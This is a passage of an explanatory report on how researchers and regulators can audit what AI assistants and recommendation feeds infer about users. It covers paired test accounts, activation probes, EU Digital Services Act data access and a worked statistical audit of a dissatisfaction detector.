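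Dash and colleagues tried to give users some protection in advance by training open models to predict what ChatGPT might store from a message and to suggest a less revealing version, such as "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" in place of "I really need to quit smoking cannabis". In a test on about 36 messages, nearly all the new versions revealed less. Warning users about what a system could infer is useful even when nobody can check its actual inferences.

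### Accounts that differ in one signal

Researchers can use test accounts to find out what a signal changes without the company's help. They set up two accounts with the same settings, have automated users do the same things on both except for one action, and compare what the platform shows each account. The platform will also show different things to two accounts that behave identically, so researchers run identical pairs as well and count only the difference beyond what they find between those pairs.

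Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, used this method to isolate the effect of watch time. Both accounts in a pair ran on the same computer, connected through the same country and scrolled past the same number of videos. One account watched certain videos for a different share of their length than the other did, ranging from a quarter of the video to four full plays. Even when both accounts behaved identically, about two-thirds of the posts they saw differed. Watching for longer changed the feed beyond that noise, about as strongly as liking a post but less than following someone. Boeker and Urman point out that users can't "unwatch" a video the way they can take back a like.

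In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in early 2025 and concluded that watch time had become the strongest signal, ahead of following and liking. In one version, both accounts watched every video in full, but one watched videos on chosen topics, such as pets and cooking, two or four times.

The new ranking is fragile. When personalization was instead measured by the popularity of the recommended videos, the accounts that watched random videos for longer seemed less personalized than their twins. As a check, Mosnar and colleagues requested the accounts' data from TikTok. The viewing history matched what the automated users had done almost exactly, but most of the likes and follows were missing. Watch time may have ranked above likes and follows partly because TikTok never registered them. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic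 Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts that passively watched partisan election videos didn't get meaningfully more political feeds. Watch time clearly influences TikTok's feed in some conditions, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

An auditor could test whether an assistant acts on unvoiced dissatisfaction by comparing two accounts. The accounts must differ in something the user does without saying anything, because an assistant that writes shorter letters after a user asks for them may only be following an instruction. For instance, both accounts could receive the same letter, after which one user copies it and stays for two minutes while the other closes the window at once. The auditor would then open a new chat on each account, make an identical request, and compare the letters.

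A single pair would prove nothing, because assistants word their replies differently each time. If the lengths of letters written for the same request have a standard deviation of 60 words, detecting an average difference of 20 words takes about 140 accounts of each kind.

Comparing paired accounts can show only whether an assistant adapts to the individual user. If the company counts the abrupt exit on a dashboard, both accounts will get the same letters. If it trains its next model on the exit, both will get the new model. In either case, the auditor would find no difference and could wrongly conclude that the company ignores the signal.

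### Reading a model's picture of its user

As a language model processes a conversation, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from those numbers, such as the user's age. If the probe predicts accurately, the model may have inferred information about the user that never appears in its replies.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built probes for a Meta model whose internals are open to anyone. They worked in four steps:

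1. They had language models write thousands of conversations with invented users of known age, gender, education and social status.
2. They added an unfinished sentence about the user, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the model's activations at the end of it.
3. They trained probes to predict each attribute from those activations.
4. They tested the probes on conversations they had held back. The best ones were right 94–98% of the time.

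The researchers also pushed the chatbot's activations towards a different value to see whether its replies would change. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's social status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

Nineteen people then tried the chatbot with a dashboard that showed its guesses and let them change the guesses. After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over whole conversations, they were right 70% of the time for men and 59% for women. Five participants called the display uncomfortable and seven worried about privacy, but most participants strongly wanted to see it. One said that if such a picture existed anyway, she would "rather see it and be able to adjust it". Most of the participants were students or researchers, so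 other people might react differently.

The probes' high scores are weaker evidence than they seem. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on only the words of the same conversations, and it scored 92–98%. The invented users had been written to reveal their attributes, so a probe could score well even if the model had formed no representation of them. The Hawaii example is better evidence because a change inside the model altered what it told the user.

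Chen and colleagues did not include mood among their attributes. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 13 attributes, including the user's perceived emotional state, which could take the value "frustrated". They gave three small open models real conversations and asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user. They then trained probes to recover the model's answers from its activations. For comparison, they trained other probes on messages containing explicit cues they had planted about the user. The table shows one model's results, averaged over the attributes, with 1 as a perfect score.

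| Probe trained on | Score on planted cues | Score on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Planted cues | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| The model's beliefs about real users | 0.72 | 0.70 |

An auditor who trained a probe on messages such as "I'm frustrated" might get near-perfect results in the laboratory but miss most of what a model infers from a reworded request. Holmov and colleagues' probes do much better on natural conversations. But their score measures agreement with the model's own belief, so it helps establish whether the model infers frustration, not whether the user is frustrated.

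*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports that the emotion in a text stays detectable inside language models for hundreds of tokens. Brief annoyance early in the tenant's chat could still be detectable when the model writes her next draft.

Outsiders can probe a model only if its internals are open, so they can't probe the leading assistants unless the makers cooperate. A probe also can't find a detector that runs outside the model. Claude Code, for example, checks for swearing with a few lines of ordinary code, which no probe of Claude would have revealed.

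*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes an interface called Latent Mirror, in which people could ask what a model has inferred about them over months of use, including from emotional cues, and correct it. The tenant might find that the model has inferred she dislikes formal letters, and tell it to stop assuming so. Latent Mirror is only an idea for now, and would need more reliable probes than those described above.

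### Whether EU law opens assistants to researchers

The Digital Services Act, which the European Commission is using against TikTok's feed, also gives researchers a right to data, and this right may soon cover ChatGPT. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties this brings, which include assessing risks to users' mental well-being.

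Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe two routes to data under Article 40 of the Act:

- Vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks, or how well a company reduces them. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm news sites by taking away their clicks.
- Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, can have whatever is publicly accessible on the service. This is little help with dissatisfaction, because the tenant's chats are private.

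Neither route clearly covers ordinary chats. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and designated it because of its search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If regulators reject that argument, a researcher might get data on searches that users abandoned but not on chats in which they asked for the same letter twice.

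Even if the Act covers chats, a company could dispute what it has to hand over. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, observes that neither the Act nor the more detailed rules on researchers' access define "data", and that platforms narrow the word to aggregated, anonymized, predefined datasets. That reading would exclude a dissatisfaction score for each message. Researchers must also connect their request to a systemic risk. An assistant that had learned to exploit distressed users would probably qualify, but one that wrote a user too short a letter hardly would.

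The right has some force. *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that X had to produce a plan for giving researchers access, and that the Commission accepted the plan in July. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a keynote by the researcher Katrin Weller, calls the access "helpful, but not a perfect solution", which seems accurate.

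Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission can demand information from a designated service and open an investigation. It could ask OpenAI whether the company estimates users' dissatisfaction and which teams see the result. This is a more promising way to learn where an inference goes than anything an outside researcher can do.

Designated companies must also publish yearly risk assessments and reports by outside auditors. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found these documents so long and legalistic that they built an AI tool to search them. An auditor's report on an assistant could include the tests described next, though the Act doesn't specifically require them.

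### A worked audit

A hypothetical assistant flags 10% of users who request letters as probably dissatisfied, and shows them a shorter draft under the long one. The company says it uses the flag for nothing else, and it gives an auditor full access. All the results below are invented.

The auditor starts with the company's list of the signals its system treats as dissatisfaction and checks it with test accounts. On 50 accounts, testers reword their requests and leave abruptly. On another 50, they accept the first letter the assistant writes. If the system flags 40 accounts in the first group and 5 in the second, it works roughly as the company described. The auditor also tests signals that aren't on the list, such as long pauses, because finding an undisclosed signal would be more serious than finding that a listed one is weak.

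To find out whether the flags are right, the auditor asks 400 flagged users whether the first letter gave them what they wanted, and 33% say that it didn't. The margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.33 × 0.67 / 400) ≈ 0.046

The true share is therefore likely to be within 4.6 percentage points of 33%, or between about 28% and 38%. Halving the margin would take four times as many answers. The auditor also needs 400 answers from each group she wants to compare. If only 100 of the 400 people write in a second language, the margin for them is about 9 points, which is too wide to show whether the system misreads them more often.

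She also asks 400 users the system didn't flag, because surveying only flagged users can't reveal how many dissatisfied users it missed. Suppose 8% of these 400 are dissatisfied. Then out of every 1,000 users, the system flags 100, of whom 33 are dissatisfied, and doesn't flag 900, of whom 72 are dissatisfied. A flagged user is about four times as likely to be dissatisfied as an unflagged one, but the system still misses more than two-thirds of dissatisfied users.

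These margins account only for chance, and people who don't answer can distort the result far more. If the auditor had to approach 2,000 flagged users to get her 400 answers, the true share who were dissatisfied could be anywhere from 7%, if the other 1,600 were all content, to 87%, if they were all dissatisfied. Neither extreme is likely, but a higher response rate would improve this audit more than a larger sample would.

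To measure what the flag changes, the company switches it off for a random half of flagged users. The system still records whom it would have flagged, but those people see only the long letter. A week later, the auditor asks everyone in both groups whether they regret the letter they sent. If 20% regret it without the short draft, and she wants to be able to detect a fall to 18%, each group needs:

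(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.82) / (0.20 − 0.18)² ≈ 6,000 users

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. Detecting a smaller fall would require far more people.

| Regret falls from 20% to | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 15% | 900 |
| 18% | 6,000 |
| 19% | 25,000 |

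Recording the flags in both groups greatly reduces the number of people the audit needs. Without those records, the auditor would have to compare all users, and since only one in ten gets a flag, the two-point fall would shrink to 0.2 points. If regret is equally common among unflagged users, she would then need about 625,000 people per group.

If she does find a fall from 20% to 18%, the short draft has spared about one in 50 flagged users a letter they would have regretted. The detector is then useful even though it is wrong two times out of three, but the same flags might do harm if the assistant replaced the long letter with the short one. The average could also hide harm, since the feature might have helped 5% of people and hurt 3%.

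Finally, the auditor looks for the flags on her test accounts in every system she can search, including customer support, sales and advertising. If a salesperson's screen shows that one of the testers is frustrated, the company has broken its own rule. If she finds nothing, she has cleared only the systems she searched, so she also checks the logs of who has opened the table of flags. She then requests each test account's data as an ordinary user would. If the copy the company sends her leaves out a flag that is in its records, users can't rely on the copy.

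### Privacy, leading questions and drift

This kind of audit requires more data about users than the assistant needs. The company has to know whom it flagged as dissatisfied, ask them how they felt and keep their answers. To compare groups, it may need to record users' first languages or disabilities. It must also keep making the inference for a control group, which won't reassure people who object to the inference itself.

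The company can limit this intrusion but not remove it. If it asks users inside the chat whether the inference was accurate, it can add each answer to a tally and discard the name at once. To ask about regret, it has to keep the name linked to the chat for a week. Volunteers could supply the more sensitive details, as donors did for Dash and colleagues. Those researchers kept the data on secure servers and promised to delete it within three years of finishing, though they passed some of it to GPT-4o for labelling, under terms that restricted the use of the data for training. Auditing a small sample is still less intrusive than running an unaudited detector on everyone, provided that somebody would act on a bad result.

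Asking people also alters what they report. The tenant may not have thought about her letter again until someone asked if she regretted it, and the question may lead her to find something to regret. Or she might say it was fine out of politeness, especially if the assistant is the one asking. Both groups in the comparison of regret get the same question, so much of this distortion cancels out there, but it remains in the estimate of accuracy, so the 33% could be off by more than its margin of error. The auditor can test for this by giving random groups different wordings, or by having an independent body ask. If the wording moves the estimate from 33% to 45%, she should report both figures.

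The hardest objection to answer is that a company can pass an audit and then change the system. Mosnar and colleagues warn that one-off findings often hold only briefly, and their own results differed from those of three years earlier. A model updated about every five hours, as Cursor's is, would go through some 1,700 versions between yearly audits. A company might also recognize the auditor's accounts and treat them differently. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards, apparently because they looked like ordinary bots.

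A continuous audit would be better. The company could turn the inference off for a small random group of real users, rotate the group regularly so that nobody loses a useful feature for long, and publish a comparison of users' regret with and without the inference after each major update. Real users are harder to single out than test accounts, and the company could tell within weeks if the detector had stopped helping. It would still have to report every new use of the flag, because the comparison wouldn't reveal that the sales team had started reading it.
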